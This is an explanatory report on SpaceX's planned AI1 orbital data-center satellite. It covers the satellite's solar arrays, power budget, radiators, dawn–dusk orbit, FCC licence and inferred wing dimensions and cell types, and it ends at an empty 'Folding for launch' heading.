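# SpaceX's AI1 satellite: structure, solar arrays and power budget

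## What AI1 is and how a satellite gets and uses power

AI1 is a satellite that SpaceX plans to build as a small data center in orbit. It would run artificial intelligence (AI) computations on electricity from its own solar panels and return the results by laser through Starlink, the company's existing network of internet satellites. SpaceX showed the design in a video on June 8, 2026, and by June 25 had named the planned constellation of these satellites Starmind (Wall, 2026, *Another 'Star' is born*). TechSpot compared each AI1 to a single rack of AI servers with solar arrays, radiators and propulsion around it. No AI1 has flown, so every figure for it is a design figure.

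On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator for satellite communications, authorized up to one million Starmind satellites and gave SpaceX until November 2033 to launch the first (Canales, 2026, *SpaceX Won't Put a Million Data Centers in Orbit*). SpaceX's *Starmind* web page gives late 2027 as the earliest start of deployment. Nvidia will supply the computer, at least at first, and announced a platform for these satellites on December 1 (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*).

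Quartz quoted Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, describing the satellite as "essentially a lot of solar cells, a radiator", plus some laser links. He added that it is easier to design than a Starlink satellite because it lacks the complicated antennas. His description is fair, since most of AI1, apart from the computer, either collects power or sheds the heat the computer produces.

### From sunlight to electricity

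Power is the rate at which energy is produced or used. One watt is one joule per second, and a kilowatt (kW) is 1,000 watts, somewhat less than an electric kettle draws. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy a 1 kW load uses in one hour. Engineers size solar arrays in kilowatts and batteries in kilowatt-hours. SpaceX gives the AI1 computer's average power as 120 kW, which comes to 2,880 kWh over a day.

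At Earth's average distance from the Sun, sunlight above the atmosphere delivers about 1,361 watts per square meter (W/m²) to a surface that faces the Sun directly. This rises by about 3% in early January, when Earth is closest to the Sun, and falls by about 3% in early July. Angle matters far more than season, because a panel tilted 60° away from the Sun catches only half as much light as one that faces it. A satellite that depends on its solar arrays therefore has to keep them pointed at the Sun.

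Solar cells turn part of that light into electricity. Light knocks electrons loose inside a semiconductor, and the cell's structure drives them round a circuit. A panel's power per area is its electrical output divided by its area. Quartz gives 250 W/m² for AI1, so a 10 m² panel would produce 2.5 kW. About 13.6 kW of sunlight falls on that panel, so roughly 18% of the light becomes electricity. A little of the rest reflects away, but most of it warms the panel. The panel gives off this heat from its front and back, so the satellite's radiators don't have to handle it.

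The array rating is the power that a manufacturer states for the whole solar array, 2.5 kW for the example panel and 150 kW for AI1. The rating holds only under certain conditions, because cells produce less when hot and charged particles in space damage them year after year. Engineers therefore distinguish output at the beginning of life from output at the end of life. If the example panel loses a tenth of its output over its time in orbit, it drops from 2.5 kW to 2.25 kW, and a load that needs 2.4 kW will eventually have to draw less power.

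Mass is the other constraint, because every kilogram has to go up on a rocket. Specific power is power divided by mass, in watts per kilogram (W/kg). If the 10 m² panel has a mass of 25 kg, the array alone has a specific power of 100 W/kg. If the whole satellite, including the panel, has a mass of 100 kg, its specific power is only 25 W/kg. Interpreting a specific power figure therefore requires knowing which mass was used. SpaceX gives 70 kW per ton for AI1, or 70 W/kg if it means metric tons of 1,000 kg. It calls this figure "vehicle efficiency", which suggests that the mass is that of the whole satellite rather than the array.

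The choice of solar cell affects both measures. In a May 29, 2026 letter to the FCC, SpaceX (2026) described its Starlink arrays as mostly lightweight, flexible thin-film material, and it used that design in its debris analysis for the orbital data centers. A thin, flexible array can save mass even if its cells convert less of the light into electricity than the most expensive space cells do. But less efficient cells need more area to produce the same power, and a bigger array is harder to fold, unfold and hold steady.

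### From the array to the computer

Each solar cell produces direct current at a low voltage, so builders wire many cells in series to form a string. The power a string delivers depends on its operating voltage, and the voltage that gives the most power changes with temperature and light. A controller between the array and the rest of the satellite keeps adjusting the operating voltage to stay near that value.

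The electricity then has to travel from AI1's wings, which span 70 m, to a computer in the middle. Cables turn some of it into heat, and the loss grows with the square of the current. Carrying 150 kW takes 1,500 amperes at 100 volts but about 190 at 800 volts, so the same cable wastes roughly one sixty-fourth as much power at the higher voltage. High voltage is therefore attractive for a satellite of this size, although it brings a risk of arcing between exposed conductors in the thin charged gas of low orbit. Processors run at around one volt, so converters near the chips have to lower the voltage in stages, each of which typically loses a few percent of the power. The chips therefore receive somewhat less power than the array produces, and a published figure for a computer's draw can refer to the power before or after those last conversions.

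Batteries supply power when the array produces less than the satellite needs, which happens in Earth's shadow and can happen in sunlight if the computer briefly draws more than the array can supply. The array must later recharge them. If a satellite needs a steady 1 kW and spends a third of every orbit in darkness, its array must produce 1.5 kW in sunlight, 1 kW for the load and 0.5 kW for recharging, plus a little more because batteries return less energy than they take in. A satellite in an orbit with little shadow therefore needs a smaller array and a smaller battery. Starmind satellites will still carry batteries. SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, an attachment to the license application, lists them among the parts that the company will monitor for faults.

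The satellite's power goes to two kinds of load. The compute payload is the AI computer itself, including its processors, memory and the links between them. SpaceX says the payload draws 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. The housekeeping load is everything else, including coolant pumps, thrusters, laser links and control electronics.

AI1's housekeeping load should include little radio transmission, unlike that of a communications satellite. Starlink satellites spend much of their power transmitting by radio to users on the ground. Starmind satellites would send their traffic by laser to Starlink satellites, which would relay it to ground stations, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026). SpaceX told the regulator that the Starmind satellites' own radios are a cold backup and that normally none of the satellites would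 be transmitting by radio. The satellites would still need power for thrusters, which have to raise each one to its working altitude, hold it there against the faint drag of the upper atmosphere, steer it around other objects and finally dispose of it. Some of this demand comes in bursts, since SpaceX's satellites averaged roughly 40 maneuvers each in 2025, by the company's count.

The housekeeping load, even if small, draws on the same 150 kW as the computer. The array's rating equals the computer's peak draw, so when the computer runs at its peak, the battery would have to power the pumps and thrusters.

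### From electricity to heat

Nearly all the electricity that a computer uses ends up as heat. A processor's transistors charge and discharge tiny capacitances billions of times a second, and electrical resistance turns the energy into heat. The computer's output carries away practically no energy. The satellite also sends out some energy as laser light and, when a thruster fires, in its exhaust, and it stores some while its battery charges. These amounts are small compared with the computer's average draw of 120 kW, so the satellite has to shed about 120 kW of heat continuously while the computer runs at that average.

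A data center on the ground can transfer its heat to air or water. A satellite is surrounded by vacuum, which insulates it like the empty gap in a thermos flask, so it can shed heat only by thermal radiation, the infrared light that every warm surface emits. In AI1, pumps would move liquid coolant from the computer through large radiator panels, which would radiate the heat into space. Quartz reported that the design has redundant pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids. Without such protection, a hole the size of a pinhead could drain a loop and disable part of the cooling.

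The heat a radiator emits is proportional to its area and to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. One side of an ideal surface emits about 460 W/m² at 27 °C and about 850 W/m² at 77 °C, so hotter coolant allows a much smaller radiator, up to the temperature the chips can tolerate. Real surfaces emit a little less than ideal ones, and they also absorb sunlight and heat from the Earth, which reduces their net heat loss.

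SpaceX presents cooling as an advantage of space, where it says heat "radiates freely into the vacuum". It says the satellites would cut the power overhead of cooling by an order of magnitude compared with data centers on the ground, because they need no chillers, cooling towers or fans. This is plausible for electricity use, since a coolant pump uses far less power than a refrigeration plant, but cooling in orbit also requires radiators, which add area and mass to the satellite.

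### Shadow, beta angle and the dawn–dusk orbit

The array produces power only in sunlight, and when it is in sunlight depends on the satellite's orbit. AI1 would fly in low Earth orbit, the region up to about 2,000 km above the surface. TechSpot gives its altitude as 600 km. At that height a satellite moves at about 7.6 km per second and circles the Earth in about 97 minutes, or about 15 times a day. In most such orbits, it passes through the Earth's shadow each time around, which is called an eclipse. When an eclipse begins, the array's output drops to zero within seconds, the battery takes over, and the whole structure cools until the satellite returns to sunlight.

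The length of an eclipse depends on the beta angle, the angle between the direction of the Sun and the plane of the orbit. Eclipses are longest when beta is zero, because the Sun then lies in the plane of the orbit and the satellite crosses the middle of the Earth's shadow. At 90°, the orbit faces the Sun, and the satellite travels above the line between day and night without entering the shadow. Between these extremes, eclipses get shorter as beta rises, and above a certain angle they stop. That angle is lower for higher orbits, because the Earth blocks less of the sky there.

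Beta normally changes over time. The direction of the sunlight turns by almost 1° a day as the Earth travels round the Sun. The plane of the orbit also turns, because the Earth bulges at the equator and the extra mass there pulls the plane slowly around the planet's axis. In a sun-synchronous orbit, the plane turns at the same rate as the sunlight. Designers achieve this by tilting the orbit slightly past the poles, to about 97.7° from the equator at the altitudes where SpaceX intends to start. The satellite then crosses each latitude at about the same local solar time all year.

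But not every sun-synchronous orbit keeps a satellite in sunlight. A satellite in a sun-synchronous orbit that crosses the equator at noon and midnight local time passes through Earth's shadow on every lap. To stay in the light, it has to cross near 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. instead. This path, called a dawn–dusk sun-synchronous orbit, follows the line between day and night. Google chose it for Project Suncatcher, its own plan for AI satellites, according to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* The Sun also stays on roughly the same side of this orbit, so a satellite like AI1 can face its arrays toward the Sun while keeping its radiators nearly edge-on to it.

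SpaceX's *Starmind* page specifies only a sun-synchronous orbit for AI1, but other evidence points to the dawn–dusk kind. *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026) describes the orbit as dawn–dusk. SpaceX states in its filings that satellites in its sun-synchronous orbits would be in sunlight more than 99% of the time, according to Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh*. A noon–midnight orbit at these altitudes would get far less sunlight. The orbital plan in SpaceX's May letter also fits a dawn–dusk orbit, since satellites meant to stay above the line between day and night would be packed into a few orbital planes. Each sun-synchronous shell (a narrow band of altitude) has just two planes with thousands of satellites in each, while the other shells have 30 planes apiece.

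Those other shells, tilted about 30° from the equator, have room for roughly as many satellites as the sun-synchronous ones. Beta there never exceeds about 53°, which is too low to avoid Earth's shadow at any of the planned altitudes, so a satellite would pass through the shadow on every orbit and need extra solar array and battery capacity. SpaceX has told the FCC that it will design different versions of its hardware for different shells, and it mentions only the sun-synchronous orbit in its public description of AI1.

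A satellite in that orbit at 600 km is in continuous sunlight for most of the year, but for some weeks around one of the two solstices it passes through the edge of the Earth's shadow on each orbit. This happens because the Earth's axis is tilted by 23.4°, which makes beta change over the year even in a dawn–dusk orbit. The page's statement that AI1 satellites "capture continuous solar power" there is therefore slightly too strong.

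## What SpaceX has disclosed, and what it has not

SpaceX is the source of nearly every published figure for AI1. Most of them first appeared in the 30-minute June 8 video, in which Musk and Ian Dahl, SpaceX's director of satellite engineering, talk with a host at the company's factory in Bastrop, Texas. SpaceX planned to price its shares on June 11 and start trading the next day, hoping to raise $75 billion. Quartz described orbital computing as central to its pitch to investors. Ars Technica, in *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026), called the video promotional.

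### The June video

Musk and Dahl sized the satellite around its computer. According to a machine-made transcript, *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026), their model was a rack of Nvidia GB300 servers with 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computing in AI. Musk put the rack's peak at about 140 kW. He said running a rack at its peak is almost impossible, and about 120 kW is a more reasonable average. Dahl said SpaceX's experience with the workloads of xAI, the AI company it bought in February, also pointed to 120 kW. That average is therefore partly an estimate of how heavily the computer will be used. Neither man said how long the satellite could sustain the full 150 kW.

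The transcript misspells Dahl's name as "Doll" and may misattribute a remark. It attributes to Dahl the remark that 150 kW at peak "seems like a reasonable place to start", but BGR's *SpaceX's First-Ever Orbital Data Center Is Coming With A Powerful Payload* credits it to Musk. The wording suggests that 150 kW is a round starting figure more than the result of detailed engineering. The same speaker called the design a "draft version".

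He then used two design assumptions to show how large the main parts would be: 250 W/m² for the solar array and about 1,400 W/m² for the radiators, which would emit heat from both faces and stand edge-on to the Sun. He called 1,400 W/m² very achievable and expected SpaceX to beat both figures over time, but he cited no test of either.

Both men relied heavily on Starlink V3, the company's next generation of internet satellites. Dahl said AI1 would use a larger version of the solar technology already planned for V3, and that its radiators would be about the size of V3's solar arrays. By SpaceX's own assumptions, a square meter of radiator handles 5.6 times as much power as a square meter of solar panel. If both have to handle 150 kW, AI1's array would be roughly five or six times the size of its radiators, and therefore of V3's arrays. SpaceX has long experience with earlier Starlink arrays,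 but in June V3 had not yet flown. The company planned to launch the first V3 satellites later in the year, according to a press article that the blogger paserbyp reposted.

In the article that paserbyp reposted, Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, disputed Musk's claim that AI1 is simpler than a Starlink satellite because it doesn't need Starlink's complicated antennas. Lewis said most satellites avoid pumped cooling because it adds mass and uses power, and that the exceptions are for human spaceflight. He expected AI1 to fail more often than Starlink satellites because of the added mechanical complexity. Musk was talking about design difficulty and Lewis about reliability, so both could be right. Lewis's point seems more important because nobody can repair the satellite in orbit.

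Figures that a company publishes just before selling shares are good evidence of what it intends to build, but not that the hardware will perform as designed. The company also chooses which figures to release. Even so, readers can check SpaceX's figures against each other whatever its motives, because the array's rating, its area and the satellite's wingspan have to be consistent. In the video, Musk said "we don't think this is a super hard problem". SpaceX was more cautious in a warning to investors, where it described its orbital AI plans as technically complex and unproven, and said they might not become commercially viable, according to a Reuters report cited in Satellite Today's *Space Is Coming for Silicon* (2026). The warning is no more neutral than the video, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk. Musk himself called the plans a best guess and not a promise, according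 to King of Computer Media's *Musk unveils ultimate blueprint* (2026).

### The published figures

SpaceX released a rendering of AI1 with its specifications along with the interview, as Bloomberg reported in *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026). The next day, ORAC (2026) copied one of the fullest written lists of the specifications from X to a pilots' forum, in *SpaceX AI Constellation*. The altitude is less certain than the other figures. Musk said "around 600 to 800 km" in the video, while TechSpot and Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing* both gave about 600 km.

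The table lists the June figures and shows which of them SpaceX repeats on its Starmind page, which it opened in July.

| Quantity | June figure | Source | On the Starmind page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed height | 20 m | ORAC | Yes |
| Wingspan | 70 m | ORAC | Yes |
| Array rating | 150 kW | Quartz, ORAC | No |
| Power per area of the array | 250 W/m² | *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* | No |
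| Average compute | 120 kW | *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* | Yes |
| Peak compute | 150 kW | *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* | Yes |
| "Vehicle efficiency" | 70 kW per ton | Tom's Hardware, ORAC | Yes |
| Radiator area | 110 m² ("up to" 110 m² in Tom's Hardware) | Tom's Hardware, ORAC | No |
| Heat output of the radiators | about 1,400 W/m² | *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* | No |
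| Altitude | about 600 km | Tom's Hardware, TechSpot | No |

The Starmind page repeats the satellite's size, the computer's power draw and the power per ton, but omits every figure for the solar array and the radiators. Checking whether the array can power the computer therefore requires the June material.

The table lists 150 kW as both the array's rating and the computer's peak draw, and some press accounts confused the two. According to *Elon Musk wants to put 1 million AI satellites in space*, each satellite would generate 150 kW at peak and 120 kW consistently. The speakers in the video mostly said just "power", but SpaceX's page labels both the 150 kW and 120 kW figures "compute payload", so they are the computer's consumption.

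### How the design changed

SpaceX applied to the FCC for the constellation on January 30, 2026. The FCC's public notice quotes the company as calling the system a "first step" toward a civilization that can use the Sun's full power.

A named design followed in March. Basenor's *SpaceX AI Sat Mini* (2026) described a satellite of that name that would generate about 100 kW and stretch more than 170 m when deployed, with later versions reaching a megawatt. The evidence for these numbers is thin, because Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories and runs a news blog, took them from a post by an X account called TeslaNewswire. The article that paserbyp reposted calls the 170 m an estimate and links it to SpaceX's first rendering, so the length may never have been an official figure.

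If the March numbers are right, the satellite's length had shrunk by more than half by June, while its power had risen by half. The change could be mostly one of shape, without much better solar cells, because an array's power depends on its area, and a short, broad array can have the same area as a long, narrow one. SpaceX also lowered its target for power per ton, from a planning figure of 100 kW to 70 kW for AI1.

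The power figures changed again on July 16, five weeks after the video, when Musk wrote on X that AI1 would supply about 250 kW at peak, with help from its battery, and about 160 kW on average, according to Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026). The increase would let the satellite carry a newer Nvidia rack with 72 Rubin GPUs. Nvidia (2026) announced on August 24 that the first Starmind satellite would use an optimized version of that system.

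Musk explained that GPUs average about two-thirds of their peak power when they run inference (using a trained AI model rather than training one) around the clock. In June, SpaceX had assumed an average of 80% of the peak. It had therefore changed both the size of the computer and its assumption about how steadily the computer would work.

The 150 kW array described in June could not, even in unbroken sunlight, power the computer described in July, which averages 160 kW. A battery can cover a short peak but not a permanent shortfall. SpaceX must have enlarged the array or raised its output per square meter, unless Musk meant something else by "average". Basenor reported no new array rating. In August, Basenor's *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026) listed the new power figures next to the old wingspan, height and radiator area.

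SpaceX's page still listed 150 kW and 120 kW in mid-August. The June figures remain the only set that includes the computer's power, dimensions, an array rating and power per ton, so outsiders can check only those figures against each other. But the satellite SpaceX eventually launches will probably be more powerful, and perhaps larger and heavier.

### The license and the schedule

Amazon's satellite business, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to deny the application. Amazon called the plan "a lofty ambition rather than a real plan". SpaceX answered its critics on March 16 in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026). The FCC's Space Bureau rejected all three petitions when it authorized the constellation on November 25.

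*FCC clears SpaceX to put up to 1 million Starmind data centers* (Riley, 2026) reports that the satellites may occupy six shells between 500 and 1,002 km, although SpaceX had asked for altitudes of up to 2,000 km. The Bureau accepted SpaceX's orbital debris plan only for satellites below 600 km. Four of the six shells are higher, and SpaceX must apply for a license modification and submit a final debris plan before using them.

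Under this condition, SpaceX can launch the first satellites with its existing license if they fly slightly below 600 km. It would need further approval for 700 or 800 km, both within the range Musk gave in the video.

SpaceX wants to retire some of the satellites in the higher shells into orbits around the Earth or the Sun, where they would stay, instead of letting them re-enter the atmosphere within five years. According to the article that paserbyp reposted, this would apply to 80% of the constellation. The Bureau deferred the request for lack of information.

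After the November 2033 deadline for the first satellite, SpaceX must have 100,000 in operation by 2035, 500,000 by 2038 and the full million by 2040. If it misses any of these deadlines, it loses the authorization. The terms Riley reported do not cover the satellites' power or mass. The license covers the backup radios, and the Bureau ruled that astronomers' concerns about the satellites' infrared brightness fell outside the scope of a radio license. The approval is therefore not evidence for AI1's power figures.

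SpaceX's schedule is much faster than the FCC's. The late-2027 start on its Starmind page depends on the planned Gigasat Factory in Bastrop, which would produce thousands of AI satellites. Musk said in the video that he expected satellite and solar production to reach "some reasonable volume" by the end of 2027. The filing for the share sale gave a later date for deployment, "as early as 2028". Quartz, citing Reuters, reported that SpaceX was telling prospective investors it was targeting late 2027 for its first demonstrations in orbit, so the two dates may refer to different stages.

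Musk's later statements mostly agree with this. On August 24 he wrote that the Nvidia system would go to orbit in the fourth quarter of 2027, "with significant scale in 2028" (quoted in King of Computer Media, 2026). Riley, also citing Musk, gave the third quarter as the earliest date. The production goal looks far harder than the first launch. King of Computer Media reported that SpaceX aims to reach a rate of one gigawatt of orbital computing a year by the end of 2027. At 120 kW per satellite, that is more than 8,000 satellites a year.

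### What is missing

SpaceX has left out several quantities that an engineer would need to work out AI1's power budget:

- The satellite's total mass. SpaceX gives only power per ton, and it doesn't specify whether the power is the peak or the average, or whether the mass includes propellant.
- The area of the solar panels. Dividing the array rating by the power per area gives an estimate, provided that both figures apply under the same conditions.
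- The type of solar cell. The company's May letter to the FCC described thin-film Starlink arrays, and Dahl pointed to V3's solar technology, but neither statement identifies the cell that AI1 will use.
- The battery's capacity and the power it can deliver. Both matter more since July, because the new peak depends on the battery.
- The housekeeping load. Musk mentioned roughly a terabit of laser capacity (presumably per second) but not the power needed to run the lasers, and SpaceX has given no figure for the pumps or thrusters.
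- The coolant, its temperature, and whether the 110 m² of radiator counts one face of each panel or both. Lewis expects the coolant to be ammonia, which the International Space Station uses.

The Starmind page gives no design life, but the article that paserbyp reposted cites an FCC filing in which SpaceX said each satellite would operate for five years.

SpaceX has also not said whether the 150 kW array rating applies at the beginning or the end of those five years. If it applies at the beginning and the array loses a tenth of its output, it would produce 135 kW by the end. That would cover the computer's June average of 120 kW and leave 15 kW for everything else, but the battery would have to supply extra power at every peak. If the rating applies at the end, the same loss means the array would produce about 167 kW when new, enough to run the computer at the full 150 kW with about 17 kW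 left over.

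## The structure and solar arrays, worked out from the published dimensions

Dividing AI1's array rating by its power per area gives the area of the array, which SpaceX has not published:

150,000 W ÷ 250 W/m² = 600 m²

This assumes the 250 W/m² applies to the whole panel surface, including the narrow gaps between cells. If it applies only to the cells, the panels would be about 5% larger.

AI1's 70 m wingspan is slightly longer than the 68.4 m of a Boeing 747-8, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* pointed out. Its 600 m² array is also a little larger than the jet's wing area of about 550 m².

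### The shape of the wings

A rectangle 70 m wide and 20 m tall has an area of 1,400 m², so 600 m² of panels would fill about 43% of AI1's outline. If each wing were 20 m deep (measured at right angles to the span), the panels would take up 30 m of the span and leave 40 m empty. More likely, the panels run along most of the span and are much shallower than 20 m. Spread evenly over all 70 m, they would be about 8.6 m deep.

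The computer sits in the middle, so some of the span probably has no panels. The wider this gap, the deeper the wings have to be:

| Gap in the middle | Length of each wing | Depth of each wing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 m | 8.6 m |
| 5 m | 32.5 m | 9.2 m |
| 10 m | 30 m | 10 m |
| 20 m | 25 m | 12 m |

A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article also arrived at 600 m² and guessed the dimensions in the last row. SpaceX has not given the size of the gap, so a depth of 9 to 12 m is an inference.

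The rest of the 20 m is probably radiator. SpaceX's schematic shows solar arrays, a central compute module and deployable radiators, according to Tesla North's *SpaceX Just Unveiled Its First AI Satellite*. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026) describes the radiators as vertical. If the 110 m² of radiator spans the full 20 m, its average width is 5.5 m.

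The larger computer that Musk described in July would draw an average of 160 kW. At 250 W/m², the computer alone would need 640 m² of panel, which would make the wings about 0.6 m deeper if their span stayed the same.

### What 250 W/m² implies about the cells

A panel that produces 250 W/m² converts roughly 18% of the sunlight reaching it. Its cells must be more efficient than that, because the panel loses some output to gaps, heat and wiring.

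To make up for these losses, the cells would need an efficiency of about 22% in space sunlight. In charts for the solar company mPower Technology, Okandan (2022) says the cells in its silicon panels cover more than 95% of the surface. Manufacturers usually test cells at 25 °C, but a panel in constant sunlight might run at about 60 °C. A modern silicon cell loses roughly a quarter of a percent of its output for each degree of warming, or about 9% over those 35 degrees. If wiring loses another 2%, the panel produces 0.95 × 0.91 × 0.98, or about 85%, of what cells covering its whole surface would produce in the test.

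Most published efficiencies for silicon cells are for sunlight at ground level. Silicon is less efficient in space, where more of the light is at wavelengths it uses poorly. *Investigation of p-Type Silicon Heterojunction Radiation Hardness* reports an efficiency of 15.1% for one cell in ground-level sunlight and about 13.4% in space sunlight. By the same ratio, AI1's cells would need an efficiency of 24% to 25% in ground-level sunlight to meet SpaceX's figure. Good mass-produced silicon cells reach that, so the figure is demanding but doesn't require a new kind of cell.

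SpaceX may instead have quoted the panel's output at 25 °C. Cells about 20% efficient in space sunlight would then be enough, but an array rated at 150 kW would produce only about 137 kW at its working temperature.

### Silicon or multi-junction cells

Most satellites use multi-junction cells, which stack several semiconductors so that each absorbs a different part of the spectrum. Engineers also call them III-V cells, after the periodic table groups that most of their ingredients come from. Spectrolab, a US manufacturer, makes them from gallium indium phosphide, gallium arsenide and germanium, with efficiencies of up to 33%, according to SatNow's *Spectrolab Advances Spacecraft Power Generation with Multi-Junction Photovoltaic Technologies*. New Space Economy's *NASA State of the Art Report* (2024), a summary of a NASA survey, lists the best efficiency as over 32%.

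With 32%-efficient cells and similar losses, a panel would produce about 375 W/m². AI1 would then need about 400 m² of array, a third less than the area calculated from SpaceX's figures.

Silicon's main advantage is cost. Okandan puts mPower's silicon product at less than a fifth of the cost of gallium arsenide, while the radiation paper says silicon costs two to three orders of magnitude less than III-V cells. The cost of preparing and packaging silicon for space probably explains the gap. Production capacity for III-V cells is also limited, according to *A major breakthrough for photovoltaic technology in space*, from the French public research organization CEA. SpaceX's goal of one gigawatt of orbital computing a year would take about 4 km² of silicon panel annually.

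The comparison is less clear for mass because silicon cells can be very thin. CEA's *Ultra thin heterojunction photovoltaic cells for space* describes flexible silicon cells that are 60 micrometers thick, about the width of a hair, and have a third of the standard mass.

Multi-junction cells withstand radiation better than silicon cells. Fast electrons and protons in orbit knock atoms out of place in a cell's crystal, and the resulting defects trap charges before they reach the contacts. In a thinner silicon wafer the charges travel a shorter distance, so the same damage reduces the cell's power less. CEA's *TOPCon solar cells space* recommends thin wafers for this reason, along with "p-type" silicon, which contains a small amount of an added element such as gallium.

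SpaceX's 250 W/m² fits silicon much better than multi-junction cells, and existing silicon products come very close. Fraunhofer ISE's *Silicon Photovoltaics Make Power Generation in Space More Cost-Effective* describes a module that the German research institute developed with the US company Source Energy. It produces 15.6 W from 629 cm², or 248 W/m², at 25 °C. AI1 would need about 9,600 of these modules for a 150 kW array. Source Energy says it can make its panels for less than $5 per watt, so the array's panels would cost less than $750,000.

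A SpaceX job advertisement, *Device Physics Engineer, Solar Cells (Starlink)*, points to the same conclusion. It describes a high-volume factory in Bastrop for silicon heterojunction cells and lists AI satellites among their uses. A heterojunction cell is a silicon wafer with very thin layers of less ordered silicon on its faces, which reduce the loss of charges at the surface. The advertisement asks for cells that tolerate radiation and exceed 250 W/kg. That figure is power per mass, and it matches the number for AI1's power per area only by coincidence.

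Some doubt remains about the exact process. Another SpaceX advertisement, for a manufacturing specialist, lists diffusion and firing furnaces. Makers of heterojunction cells normally avoid both because high heat damages the thin surface layers, so SpaceX may also be planning a more conventional silicon cell. In its May letter, SpaceX also described Starlink arrays as "thin-film", which usually means cells deposited as a coating rather than made from wafers. SpaceX may have used the term loosely for thin, flexible silicon, or AI1's cells may differ from those on its current satellites. Silicon is still the most likely choice because it fits both the power per area and the factory.

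### Making the cells in Bastrop

The specifications SpaceX released in June describe the array as "SpaceX-manufactured solar technology from Bastrop, Texas", according to ORAC. The company plans to carry out nearly every step there, from growing silicon crystals and cutting them into wafers to making the cells and assembling them into panels. SpaceX says in an August 31 job advertisement, *Materials Engineer, Solar Cell Characterization* (2026), that it is bringing cell manufacturing in-house "end-to-end".

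SpaceX began building its Bastrop solar cell factory before it showed the satellite. In mid-May, The Real Deal's *SpaceX well into building out 1M sf Bastrop solar cell factory* (2026) reported that work was well advanced and that SpaceX had filed permits for a 1.1-million-square-foot building (about 100,000 m²). Permit filings that Bloomberg obtained for *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026) show two floors, each designed to make five gigawatts of cells. In July, SpaceX advertised a job, *Quality Inspector, Solar Cells (Starlink)* (2026), in a department called "AI Satellite Solar Production".

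If the factory makes ten gigawatts of cells a year, it could supply more than 60,000 AI1 satellites in that time, about ten times as many as the one-gigawatt goal requires. Some of the cells would go to Starlink and Starship, SpaceX's new rocket. The permits and advertisements are good evidence that SpaceX is committed to making its own cells, but they don't show how well the cells work. Processes of this kind usually take many months to reach their intended efficiency and yield, so the first AI1 satellites could fly with cells below SpaceX's target or with cells bought from another company.

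### Output after several years

Fraunhofer ISE expects the Source Energy modules to retain 76% of their original output after seven years in space. That is a loss of about 3.8% a year if the rate is constant. After AI1's planned five years of operation, panels with the same rate of loss would retain about 82%:

150 kW × 0.82 ≈ 123 kW

The power per area would fall from 250 to about 205 W/m². But radiation damage tends to reduce output fastest at first, so the array might produce a little less than 123 kW after five years. The loss also depends on the orbit, the cell and the thickness of its protective cover.

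SpaceX's 250 W/m² is probably a figure for new panels rather than panels at the end of their life, unless AI1's cells degrade much more slowly than Source Energy's. To produce 250 W/m² after losing 18%, a panel would have to start at about 305 W/m². Allowing for gaps, heat and wiring, its cells would need an efficiency of nearly 30% on the ground scale, slightly above silicon's theoretical limit of about 29.4%. Even if SpaceX quotes output at 25 °C, they would need about 27%, close to the best laboratory cells.

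Thin silicon cells can also lose more than this. The 13.4% efficiency in the radiation paper is for a 60-micrometer cell after a heavy dose of electrons. Even with no gaps and no heating, 600 m² of such cells would produce only about 109 kW. That dose may be larger than AI1 would receive in five years, so its cells may degrade less. In an advertisement for a device physics engineer, SpaceX asks for predictions of lifetimes of 25 years or more, which suggests that it wants much more durable cells, at least for some vehicles.

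### How the parts fit together

SpaceX has published a layout but not the engineering reasons for it, so most of the reasons here are inferences. The computer is in the center with a wing on each side, so the wings balance, power travels at most about 35 m, and the coolant has a short path to the radiators. If the computer were at one end, some of the current would have to cross the whole span, and the weight of the equipment there would make the satellite harder to control.

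The panels face the Sun and the radiators stand edge-on to it, so the two are at right angles. The radiators therefore catch almost no direct sunlight and cast very little shadow on the panels. They still need some distance from the panels, which become hot and give off heat. This is another reason to expect a gap in the middle of the span.

The satellite can rotate around the line toward the Sun while keeping its radiators edge-on to the Sun. In a dawn–dusk orbit, the angle of this rotation affects both heat and drag. In one position, the radiators move edge-first through the thin air, but one side faces the Earth and absorbs heat from it. After a quarter turn, they are edge-on to the Earth as well as the Sun, but one broad side faces forward and increases drag. SpaceX has not said which position it would use.

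### Flying edge-on

A dawn–dusk orbit also reduces air drag on the solar panels. Sunlight arrives almost at right angles to the satellite's path, so a panel facing the Sun travels nearly edge-first. In an orbit that passes over the noon and midnight sides of the Earth, a panel that keeps facing the Sun meets the air broadside twice per revolution.

The alignment is worst around one solstice, when the 23.4° tilt of the Earth's axis and the orbit's own tilt of almost 8° past the poles add up to about 31°. AI1's panels would then expose up to about 310 m² to the oncoming air at two points on each orbit, and almost nothing halfway between them. The exposed area averages roughly 100 m² over a year, compared with about 380 m² for the same array in a noon–midnight orbit, so the dawn–dusk orbit removes nearly three-quarters of the drag on the panels. SpaceX could keep the panels exactly edge-on all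 year, but they would lose about 14% of the sunlight around that solstice.

At 600 km the drag is tiny in either case. With typical air density, it is about a thousandth of a newton on 100 m² of panel, the weight of a tenth of a gram. Sunlight pushes on the whole array with almost three times that force. But drag acts against the satellite's motion for years, and it can increase severalfold when the Sun is active and the upper atmosphere expands. The air is also about five times denser at 500 km, the lowest altitude the FCC authorized. Flying edge-on matters most at that altitude and during the climb after launch.

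### Folding for launch

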